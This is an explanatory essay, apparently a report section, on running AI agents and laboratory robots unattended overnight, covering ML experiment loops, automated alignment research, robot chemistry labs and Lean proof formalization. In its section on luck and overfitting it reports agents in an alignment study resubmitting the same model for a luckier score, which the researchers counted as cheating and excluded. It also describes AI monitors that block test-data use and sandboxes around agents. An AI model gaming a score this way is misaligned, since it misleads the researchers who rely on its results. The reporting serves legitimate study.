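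Unseen errors can also make the rate rise. New features broke old ones in the compiler, so each addition gave the agents more to damage. METR's tasks wouldn't reveal much of this, since each attempt starts afresh and few tasks are very long. In METR's evaluation, Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions. An agent could build on such a mistake all night while the software passed every test. Carlini warns that people who see tests pass can easily assume the job is done, when it rarely is.

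If the error rate starts at one per 16 hours and doubles every 16 hours, a night yields 9.2 useful hours, slightly less than the 10.1 at a constant rate, but a weekend yields only 10.6 instead of 15.7. If someone checked the work at 17:00 on Saturday, repaired the damage and brought the error rate back to its starting level, the weekend would yield about 21 useful hours.

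## Machine-learning experiments run through the night

A coding agent can waste a whole night by building on one early mistake. An agent doing machine-learning research can guard against this by training a small model after every change and checking whether its score improved. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, released *autoresearch*, a program that lets a coding agent run such experiments alone. Most of the experiments fail, but each takes only a few minutes and the agent doesn't build on the failures.

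### A new experiment every five minutes

A person writes the research goals in a text file and supplies the code that trains a small language model. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It changes something in the training code, such as the model's structure, the number of examples it processes at once or the rule that adjusts it as it learns.
2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text that it didn't see in training.
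4. If the score improved, it saves the change and starts the next experiment from there. If not, it goes back to the last saved version.

The score is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the unseen text, so lower is better. Measuring per byte rather than per token keeps the score from depending on token length, so the agent can change the vocabulary and still make a fair comparison, as Garry's List explains. The fixed training time also keeps the comparison fair, because a change that slows training has to make up for the examples the model no longer trains on.

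An agent running five-minute experiments can complete 12 an hour, or about 100 in a night of about eight hours. Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and it tried about 700 changes and kept 20 (about 3%), according to Fortune (2026). Running 700 five-minute experiments in a row would take 58 hours, so the "two days" may have been closer to two and a half, or some runs may have ended early or overlapped. In another of Karpathy's runs, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes (11%).

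The agent found the 20 changes on a model with 12 layers, and they also helped when Karpathy applied them all to one with 24. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the time needed to train the larger model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%, an average of about 0.6% per change. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand and thought it was in good shape. The agent found one change for about every three hours of training, while a person might not spend an afternoon looking for a 0.6% gain.

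Other users may get fewer experiments in a night. Nekkalapu (2026), in *I Let Karpathy's AutoResearch Agent Run Overnight!*, reports a little over 40. If that night lasted eight hours, each experiment took about 12 minutes, including five minutes of training. The agent presumably spent the rest choosing and writing the next change, starting the program and scoring the result.

Experiments leave much less to review in the morning than the coding agents that open 40 pull requests overnight. There is time for 192 five-minute runs between 17:00 and 9:00, which would produce five or six improvements at Karpathy's rate. Runs that don't improve the score are already rejected, so a reviewer reads only the improvements, which takes at most an hour and a half at 15 minutes each.

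### What a gate before each run would cost

The table shows how many experiments one processor could complete in a week if a person had to approve each one before it started. Like the earlier table of gate spacings, it assumes that the reviewer approves instantly, up to and including 17:00.

| Length of each run | Unattended | With approval before each run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,016 | about 480 |
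| 1 hour | 168 | 45 |
| 8 hours | 21 | 10 |
| 24 hours | 7 | 5 |
| 1 week | 1 | 1 |

With five-minute runs, the approval gate reduces the number of experiments by more than three quarters. If one run in 35 succeeds, the unattended agent would find about 58 improvements a week and the gated agent about 14, though the success rate would probably fall as the easy improvements ran out. With the gate, Karpathy's 700 runs would have taken from Monday morning to Wednesday of the following week.

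They would also have needed 700 approvals. If each approval takes a minute, the agent completes only 400 runs in a 40-hour week, and the reviewer spends almost seven hours approving changes that nearly all fail. Since a bad change will fail on its score five minutes later anyway, the reviewer adds very little. It makes more sense to approve the whole loop once, with limits on what the agent can change and how much it can spend.

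When each run takes a day, the approval gate loses only the two runs that would have started on Saturday and Sunday, and a person who looks at the results each morning may save more than that by cancelling a pointless run. Crashes are the main reason to keep an agent running outside working hours. Without one, a run that starts at 17:00 and crashes at 19:00 stays down for 14 hours until someone restarts it.

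With more processors, a researcher could finish many of the short runs during the day. One change in 35 survives, so most experiments start from the same saved version as the one before, and an agent can try several at once and lose little. Eight processors would get through 700 five-minute runs in 7 hours and 20 minutes, within one working day. The rent would be similar to that of one processor running for 58 hours, because the total processor hours would be about the same.

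### When the processors are already busy

Research groups could run experiments overnight long before they had agents. A researcher can put 50 jobs in a queue before going home, and the processors run them until morning. If queued jobs already keep the processors busy all night, an unattended agent can't add any runs.

Suppose the processors are busy throughout office hours, and other jobs already fill a share u of the nights and weekends. Using the remaining time multiplies the number of runs by 168/(40 + 128u). This factor is 4.2 if the processors normally stand idle outside office hours, 1.6 if they are busy for half of those hours, and 1.08 if they are busy for 90% of them.

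Large AI companies are probably near the low end of that range. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that these companies publish how they use their computing power. In their made-up example, 7% of that power is idle, including spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in service. A company with those figures would gain only 7.5% more computing by using every idle hour.

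An agent can still make better use of the same runs. Someone who queues 50 jobs at 17:00 has to choose them all before seeing any results, whereas an agent can look at each result before choosing the next job. If that doubled the share of experiments that succeed, the same amount of computing would produce twice as many improvements overnight.

Whether agents choose that well is less certain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on 129 moments in real research sessions, picked because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point, and another Claude model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test used only moments when the human choice was poor,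 it doesn't show that agents choose better than researchers in general. But a model that detects such a mistake at 2:00 could keep the rest of the night's computing from being wasted.

People at Anthropic still regard computing power as a major limit on research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, credits most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also credits algorithms with much of the recent progress and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research,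 even if training runs don't grow much.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45. L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If working day and night triples L and C stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. It triples only if C triples as well. The exponents are assumptions. For a company whose processors are already in full use, 1.8 is a generous figure, because agents that work at night are only part of its research labour.

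Recent evidence from Anthropic doesn't settle how much computing limits research. METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it within a year. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

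METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the result. Tadepalli points instead to compute for experiments, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Under that explanation, AI's share falls below 50%. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

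### Cheaper computing at night

Lower prices can make it worth moving work to the night even when processors aren't scarce during the day. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a batch service that charged half the normal price for requests that could wait up to 24 hours. These services suit large sets of independent requests, such as grading 10,000 answers from a newly trained model. They work poorly for an agent in a loop, which needs each reply before it can take the next step, so ten steps could take ten days.

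Off-peak discounts suit a loop better because replies come back at the normal speed. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek began charging 50% to 75% less between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, and it ended the discount that September. Those hours were night in Beijing but late morning to early evening in New York, so an American customer would have saved money by working in the daytime.

Large discounts may become rarer if computing stays scarce. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. A provider with customers on every continent also has less idle computing time to sell at a discount.

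### Alignment research with a 48-hour budget

Training a model to behave better is harder to score than training it to predict text. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, made-up facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). A team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to work on each behaviour.

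An agent reads the earlier results and proposes a training method in a short paper before testing it. The agent can then train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scores the model and posts the result where all five agents can see it. As in the compiler project, each round starts with a fresh session and a file of notes.

Every failure has between three and five tests. For each test, the program works out how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed:

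(score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline)

It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an agent can't win by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on one test, 60% on another and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero. The program also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

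Before every training run, another copy of Claude, rather than a person, reads the code and blocks methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's answers. A team produced roughly 150 scored methods in two days of agent work. A person spending 15 minutes checking the code for each one would have needed 37.5 hours, almost a full working week.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. People had given the work much of its direction by choosing the failures and the tests, but the agents did not need people to choose the direction of the search. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours on an idea for one of seven failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and improve their methods and the researchers could not. Starting the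 agents from a human idea made no difference, across 30 runs with one and 30 without.

A team of agents that started at 9:00 would, on average, have beaten the human ideas by about 15:30, without running overnight. The extra hours went into improving the methods further. Five agents working for 48 hours spent an average of 1.6 agent-hours on each of 150 methods, and the 30 minutes of training was less than a third of that.

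Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. A full 48-hour run with five agents therefore costs about $960, excluding training processors, which is equal to the cost of 6.4 hours of a researcher's time. Even a half-price discount would save only $480.

In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tested over 50 solutions. A trial of that length started at 17:00 on a Friday would finish at about 5:00 on Monday, before the working week begins. The best solution reached 65% on the combined measure of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only the ten failures they measured and is little evidence of whether the model is aligned overall.

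### Luck and overfitting

An agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that only appear to work. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, because its starting weights and the order of its training examples are random. If none of the changes had any effect, the best of 480 runs would still score about 3.0 standard deviations above the average by chance, and the best of 2,016 would score about 3.4 above it.

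As the agent works more hours, luck inflates its best result slowly, but the number of false improvements grows in proportion to the number of runs. If 1 in 100 useless changes passes as an improvement, about 5 get through in a week of office hours and about 20 in a week of running unattended day and night. If the agent then measures later changes against a lucky score, small but real improvements look like failures.

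Running each apparent winner a second time removes most of these lucky results. If a useless change again has a one in 100 chance of passing, the 20 false improvements fall to about 0.2. At a rate of one winner in 35, the repeats take up only about 3% of the runs. Some of Chen's agents instead resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues found cheating of some kind in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including 26 repeats like this, and excluded all 39.

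Repeating an experiment can't catch a change that really raises the score but doesn't improve the model in any other setting. Researchers call this overfitting, and they usually check for it with a held-out test, which the agent never sees and can't optimize for. Karpathy's larger model served a similar purpose. It trained 11% faster with the 20 changes, so as a group they can't have been luck, although some may have contributed nothing.

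Chen and colleagues used several such checks. Each team's top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a hidden test for all ten failures. The researchers then used that test to choose between the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as an independent check on the winner. They checked the chosen methods with a separate audit, in which another AI system holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case. When the researchers tried improving the score on only one test, the results didn't carry over to others. A varied set of tests therefore seems to matter more than extra nights of searching.

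Small, short experiments can also mislead about large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that have little effect, or even do harm, in small training runs but help a great deal in large ones. In one hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at small scale and 4 times as efficient at large scale. An agent could easily discard such a technique after a five-minute test. Longer runs are more likely to reveal its benefit, but a processor can complete only seven day-long runs in a week, however many hours the agent works.

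Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. A single agent would need 20 weeks to work 800 hours if limited to office hours, but less than five if it ran nonstop. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so it needs to be tested on a larger model before anyone relies on it.

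A held-out test can't help with research that has no score to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research depends on vague questions whose answers are hard to check. Agents could repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, even without meaning to mislead anyone, and both people and other agents could miss it. Researchers might then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't. For this kind of work, running an agent all night mainly gives people more to check in the morning.

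## Laboratory robots that work around the clock

A five-minute training run that fails at night wastes only a little computing time. Laboratory experiments take longer because powders have to heat up and proteins have to form, and every attempt uses up materials. Robots can handle samples at any hour, but many of the slow steps happen inside a furnace, an incubator or a measuring instrument. That equipment could already run overnight without a robot, so running the laboratory around the clock increases output by less than the increase in working hours.

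### A robot chemist in Liverpool

A robot arm on a wheeled base at the University of Liverpool spent eight days searching for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes how the robot moved between separate instruments, much as a person would. It prepared samples in batches of 16, put them under lamps and loaded them into an instrument that measured the hydrogen. A search algorithm then used the results to choose the next batch, varying ten quantities at once.

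The robot completed 688 experiments, and Burger and colleagues report that its best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with. According to LabOnline's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*, the robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours, or 21.5 hours a day.

Burger and colleagues estimate that a person can do two of these experiments a day by hand. A thousand would take 500 working days, or 700 days including weekends. The robot needs half a day of a researcher's time to set up and then runs alone. Counting only the researcher's time, they call it 500 to 1,000 times as fast as working by hand. At its normal rate of 6.2 batches a day, the robot would finish 1,000 experiments in about 10 days, which is 70 times as fast in calendar time.

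The laboratory also had an older, semi-automated method that could do 100 experiments a day in an ordinary working week. It needed 12 days for 1,000 experiments, only two more than the robot. The robot had two larger advantages. It took half a day of a researcher's time instead of five days, and its smaller batches let the algorithm learn from new results about 63 times instead of 10.

The measuring instrument limited how fast the experiments ran, because analysing a batch took 232 minutes, while preparing and illuminating one took 184. A second instrument would therefore have helped more than a faster robot. During 50 days of running in spring 2019, the robot spent 16 days handling samples, 17 days idle and 16.5 days charging or waiting at the charger. Recharging probably caused little delay, since the instrument could go on analysing samples.

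If a person had needed to approve every batch before it started, the robot could have started three each working day, at 9:00, 12:52 and 16:44. That is 15 a week, compared with 43 for a robot that never stops. The search would have taken until the Friday of its third week instead of finishing in eight days.

### A-Lab's 17-day run

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders, such as metal oxides. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. After a long dispute, they reduced this to 36 out of 57 and changed "novel" in the title to "inorganic".

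People chose the target compounds from a database of computer predictions. For each target, A-Lab then went through a loop:

1. A model trained on published recipes suggests up to five sets of starting powders, and another model predicts the temperature.
2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces and grind the cooled product.
3. An X-ray machine records the sample's diffraction pattern, a series of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models use the pattern to estimate which compounds are present.
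4. If the target makes up no more than half of the sample, a planning algorithm proposes another recipe, based on the reactions seen so far and on calculated energies.

A-Lab tested 353 recipes, or about 21 a day. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* had described a lab with eight furnaces that could make and test up to 200 samples a day, about ten times as many.

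The five recipes for a target shared one temperature so that they could go into the same furnace. If a typical load was five samples, 21 samples a day is about one load per furnace per day. A load takes more than two hours to warm up and stays at full temperature for four hours before it starts to cool, so one that goes in at 17:00 can finish overnight with nobody there. If A-Lab had needed human approval each weekday morning, it would have lost only the weekends. 17 daily loads starting on a Monday would have taken 23 days instead of 17.

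### The dispute over the new materials

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, wrote on X that the paper had "very serious problems". Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then suggested that they work together on a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

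Most of the disagreement concerns disorder. In the predicted crystals, each element has its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals, similar elements such as magnesium and nickel share positions at random. An ordered version of a known disordered crystal could count as new, but the chemist has to show that its atoms are in order. Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes, two of which had needed human help. They found four kinds of problem. All but one of the compounds had at least one of these problems, and some had more than one.

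| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The claimed structure fits the X-ray data very badly | 18 |
| The team compared the data with a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

For example, ordered Mg₃NiO₄ would produce an X-ray peak at about 21.1 degrees. A-Lab's sample had no such peak, and its pattern matched a blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. Five other compounds belong to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

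The critics had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published charts, and they don't claim their own interpretations are final. But a missing peak is hard to dismiss, and whoever claims a new material has the burden of proof.

*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In the *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, the team says it had called the materials novel because they were new to its prediction software, and hadn't meant to claim they were all unknown to science. The team re-analysed the X-ray data by hand, with reviewers checking the work, and confirmed 36 compounds, found four inconclusive and removed one that had been in the training data by mistake.

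In the correction, the A-Lab team concedes the critics' main point by no longer claiming to have discovered new materials. The two sides still apply different standards to what A-Lab made. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues treat it as a known material. It also counts samples that are little more than half target, although chemists normally want a nearly pure sample before they report a new compound. The corrected success rate of 63% therefore measures how well A-Lab makes chosen compounds and can't be used to estimate how many discoveries such a laboratory would make.

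Working nights and weekends gave A-Lab more syntheses, but their value depended on experts who could tell a new crystal from a known one. Another 17 days of experiments would have repeated the same mistake in the analysis. A-Lab reported about 17 successes a week, so an expert who needed two hours to check each one could check them all in 34 hours a week. Checking the first few on the second day would have been better, because the team could have corrected the analysis before the other two weeks of experiments.

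The problem has since come up again with MatterGen, Microsoft's AI model for proposing new materials. The model predicted a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which researchers then made. Juelsholt finds in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that it was a known disordered compound from the model's training data.

### GPT-5 and the protein experiments

In a more recent project, OpenAI connected GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, to an automated laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model planned experiments to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells.

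Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed the experiments, which ran on plastic plates with 384 small wells, each plate testing 78 mixtures four times. Software approved each plate in place of a person, rejecting any design the robots couldn't carry out. The robots filled the wells, left the mixtures to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured how much protein had formed. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

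| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 started with no earlier results; staff diluted or replaced some solutions |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 received the first results |
| 3 | 64 | Staff added some ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 got internet access, analysis tools and a leading paper; staff improved the DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | Much the same set-up |
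| 6 | 128 | Designs were chosen with a scoring guide written by experts |

The 29,527 mixtures on these 480 plates were tested over six months, and the last three rounds took only two of those months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates for the whole project.

The cost of making a standard test protein fell 40%, from $698 a gram, the best earlier result, to $422. The $698 comes from another team's published figures, so this isn't a side-by-side comparison. The $422 comes from tests that Ginkgo staff ran by hand in small tubes after the robots had found the mixture. When they tried one of the leading mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six reached a level visible in a standard laboratory test.

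People building such laboratories want robots to take over the most laborious tasks, as Riddle (2026) reports in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*. At Ginkgo, people still did several of these tasks: growing bacteria to make the cell extract, preparing the chemical solutions, and loading and unloading the machines. They also wrote the robots' instructions and bought the extra ingredients. Six people helped monitor the laboratory remotely.

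GPT-5 made few serious mistakes in its designs. Two of the 480 plates were badly flawed, and the software check missed both. In one, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells.

Six rounds of 20-hour reactions take five days if all the plates in a round run at once. The rest of the project, about six months, went into running plates in turn, preparing materials and improving the method between rounds. Working nights did little to shorten that time. In the last two months the laboratory ran 238 plates, about four a day. If it had started plates only on working days and let the reactions continue overnight, it would have had to start five or six a day, which Ginkgo's machines could perhaps have handled.

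### Longer hours, more equipment and better choices

A laboratory can finish sooner by working longer hours, by running more experiments at once or by choosing better ones so that it needs fewer. These gains multiply:

speed-up = hours × experiments per hour × saving from better choices

The Liverpool figures give the clearest estimate of how much the longer hours contribute. Working nonstop, the robot does about 694 experiments a week, compared with 10 by hand. Of this 69-fold gain, a factor of 4.2 comes from working longer hours and a factor of 16.5 from doing more experiments per hour. The robot would keep the second factor, which is close to its batch size of 16, even without working nights or weekends. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the longer hours account for about a third of the gain (ln 4.2/ln 69).

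The robot does only 1.4 times as many experiments a week as the older semi-automated method, which did 500. The other two laboratories have about the same advantage over a schedule of one start each working day.

| Laboratory | Gain from longer hours | Experiments at once | Effect of choosing the next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 4.2 times over an office-hours robot; 1.4 times over the older method | 16 per batch | Mixtures six times as active |
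| A-Lab | About 1.4 times | Up to 32 in four furnaces | 6 of the 36 compounds |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | At most about 1.4 times | 78 mixtures per plate | Unclear |

The recurring factor of 1.4 is seven days divided by five, the same gain as for gates 24 hours apart. The estimates for A-Lab and Ginkgo are rougher than Liverpool's because they assume the equipment could handle the same number of samples per day either way.

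The benefit of choosing experiments better is harder to measure. At A-Lab, models based the first recipes on published work. Those recipes produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and the planning algorithm added the other six. Burger and colleagues ran 100 simulated searches using a model fitted to their robot's data. On average, the simulations came within 5% of the best possible result after 161 experiments, while the robot ran 688. Stopping at that point would save about as much time as working through nights and weekends does, but in a real search no one can know when they have come that close.

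In the OpenAI project, results improved sharply in the fourth round, but GPT-5 got better tools and information in the same round that the staff improved the DNA and cell extract, so nobody can tell how much the model's choices contributed. The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest That Pits OpenAI Agents* reports that Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, has planned a contest between a top scientist and OpenAI's latest models. The result would be better evidence if both sides used the same equipment for the same amount of time.

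For very large searches, choosing which materials to make matters far more than how many hours the lab runs. Google DeepMind has predicted up to 2.2 million new crystals. At A-Lab's rate of about two compounds a day, making them all would take nearly 3,000 years, or about 4,000 if the lab stopped on weekends.

### What still stops the machines

Whatever software controls it, a laboratory robot can run unattended only until its supplies run out. The Liverpool laboratory had room for 624 sample vials, about six days' worth at full speed, and sent its operator a text message when they ran low. At A-Lab, people had to refill the powders and clean the X-ray sample holders. Smith and colleagues say that materials cost more than staff in an automated laboratory, so a badly planned overnight run can be expensive even with no staff present.

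Some reactions also need more time. A-Lab kept its samples at full temperature for only four hours, and many contained by-products, probably because the reactions hadn't finished. When the researchers reground some failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they got two more of the target compounds. A laboratory could use the night to heat samples for longer instead of processing more of them.

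Safety rules limit how fast the robots move and which chemistry they do. In Liverpool, the robot's base moved at no more than 0.3 metres a second and stopped if something stayed in its way. The arm stopped if it met unexpected force, and cameras recorded every station day and night. A-Lab's team left out mercury, arsenic and radioactive elements, and avoided sulfides because of handling concerns.

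Breakdowns matter most at weekends. Improvements to the Liverpool system reduced its error rate from 1.5% of samples to about 0.5% by July 2019, or roughly one error every two days at full speed. If every error stopped the laboratory until Monday, a 64-hour weekend would yield an average of 16 useful hours at the old rate and 35 at the new one. At the 0.2% that Burger and colleagues think possible, the average would be 50 hours. In practice, an operator could often check the cameras, decide it was safe to continue and restart the system from home, which would recover many of the lost hours without a night shift.

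## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A-Lab's robots could make a compound at night, but chemists had to work out whether it was new. In mathematics, a program called a *proof checker* can check the finished work at any hour, so agents can work on a proof for weeks without anyone approving the steps. People still have to make sure that the agents are proving the right statement before the run starts.

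The projects below all used Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. To show on paper that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone might just write 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In Lean, they also have to define "even" and supply the rule for taking out the 2. If they write 2(m × n) by mistake, Lean rejects the proof. A small program called the kernel makes the final check, and it accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, which are the basic assumptions of mathematics, or from something already proved. A wrong proof fails whether a person or an agent wrote it, so nobody has to trust the author.

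People used proof checkers long before agents did. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which is that oranges can't be packed more densely than the way shops stack them. Rewriting a proof for a checker, known as formalizing it, is slow for people because they have to spell out every step that a human reader would fill in.

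An agent that submits a proof at 3 a.m. can find out whether it is valid without waiting for a person. The checker rejects wrong steps, so later work can't build on them, whereas incomplete software tests can miss a bug that affects later work. The agent can still waste a night trying to prove a false statement, because Lean rejects each attempt without detecting that the statement is false.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

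According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor, and published the 129-page proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic formalized the argument in Lean.

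The agents worked through nights and weekends. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes a log of the run, which began in the early hours of Friday, August 7, and ended just after 22:00 on Monday, August 17. If it began at 2:00, it lasted 260 hours, and only 56 of them fell in office hours.

On the second Saturday, at 10:10, an agent found that one of the statements was false. The agents corrected it and finished that branch of the proof by 12:54. If a person had needed to approve the correction, the branch would have waited almost 47 hours, until Monday morning.

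The agents divided the work through Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped to build. It keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on:

1. An agent splits a hard statement into smaller ones and proves that together they imply it.
2. Other agents check that the new statements are true as written.
3. A free agent asks Prove2Me which statements are ready to work on, and takes one.
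4. Lean checks the agent's proof. Once it has accepted all the pieces, Prove2Me marks the larger statement as proved.

The second step matters because agents build on statements that nobody has proved yet. If one is false, the work that relies on it is wasted. On the last day, agents reviewing statements approved two false ones, and other agents caught both.

People did very little of the mathematics. They wrote the goal in one line of Lean, and the researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to do first. People could hardly have approved every step, because the agents proved 29,511 theorems for the final version, an average of one every 32 seconds. At a minute per theorem, one person would have needed more than 12 working weeks to approve them all, which would have delayed the project more than closed offices.

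The agents' estimates would also have been a poor guide to when a person should come back. On the first Tuesday morning, the agents estimated that one part of the proof would take "1–3 weeks", and they finished it that evening. On the second Sunday, they needed just over two hours for a step they had expected to take weeks.

The 11 days don't include some failed early attempts. Anthropic says the agents in those runs soon lost track of the project and stopped working together properly, so the team switched to Prove2Me. About 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated code, came from those failed attempts.

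The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $40 per million tokens written and $8 per million read, so the writing alone would cost about $240,000. If the agents read 14 tokens for each one they wrote, as the agents on the C compiler did, reading would add almost $700,000 at full price. The run used an internal model, so these figures show only what an outside customer might pay for a similar run.

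### The same proof with 1,000 agents

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. One agent led and 999 helped, sharing tasks and notes through a database. A timer replaced a small part of the researcher's work by sending the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

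Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, compares the second run's 30 hours with the first run's 11 days. But the second run used a newer model, and Anthropic started its agents off with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed and 47 smaller results from the first proof. The agents finished about 9 times as fast because they wrote a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as quickly.

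Adding agents also makes the night hours less useful. A run of 28.7 hours that starts at 9:00 on Monday ends at 13:42 on Tuesday. If it ran only in office hours, it would end at the same time on Thursday, just two days later. It would still finish much sooner than the first team did working day and night, though the head start explains part of the difference.

Lean doesn't protect a run from the agents' other actions or from technical failures. Each of the 1,000 agents worked in its own sandbox without internet access, and an automatic check examined every command and file edit before it took effect. In earlier trials, Anthropic had put about 100 agents on one shared machine. More than half of those runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

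Smaller projects can also run day and night. In another Anthropic experiment, agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Three days of nonstop work would take 1.8 weeks in office hours.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification is a proof that the list of these simple groups is complete. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

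*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company Axiom Math produced a Lean version of the proof. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result has 43.1 million lines. If Axiom's agents wrote as many tokens per line as Anthropic's did in the first Fermat run, they wrote about 20 billion tokens, which would cost $800,000 at Fable 5.2's price. The second Fermat run used more than twice as many tokens per line as the first, so the true cost could be very different.

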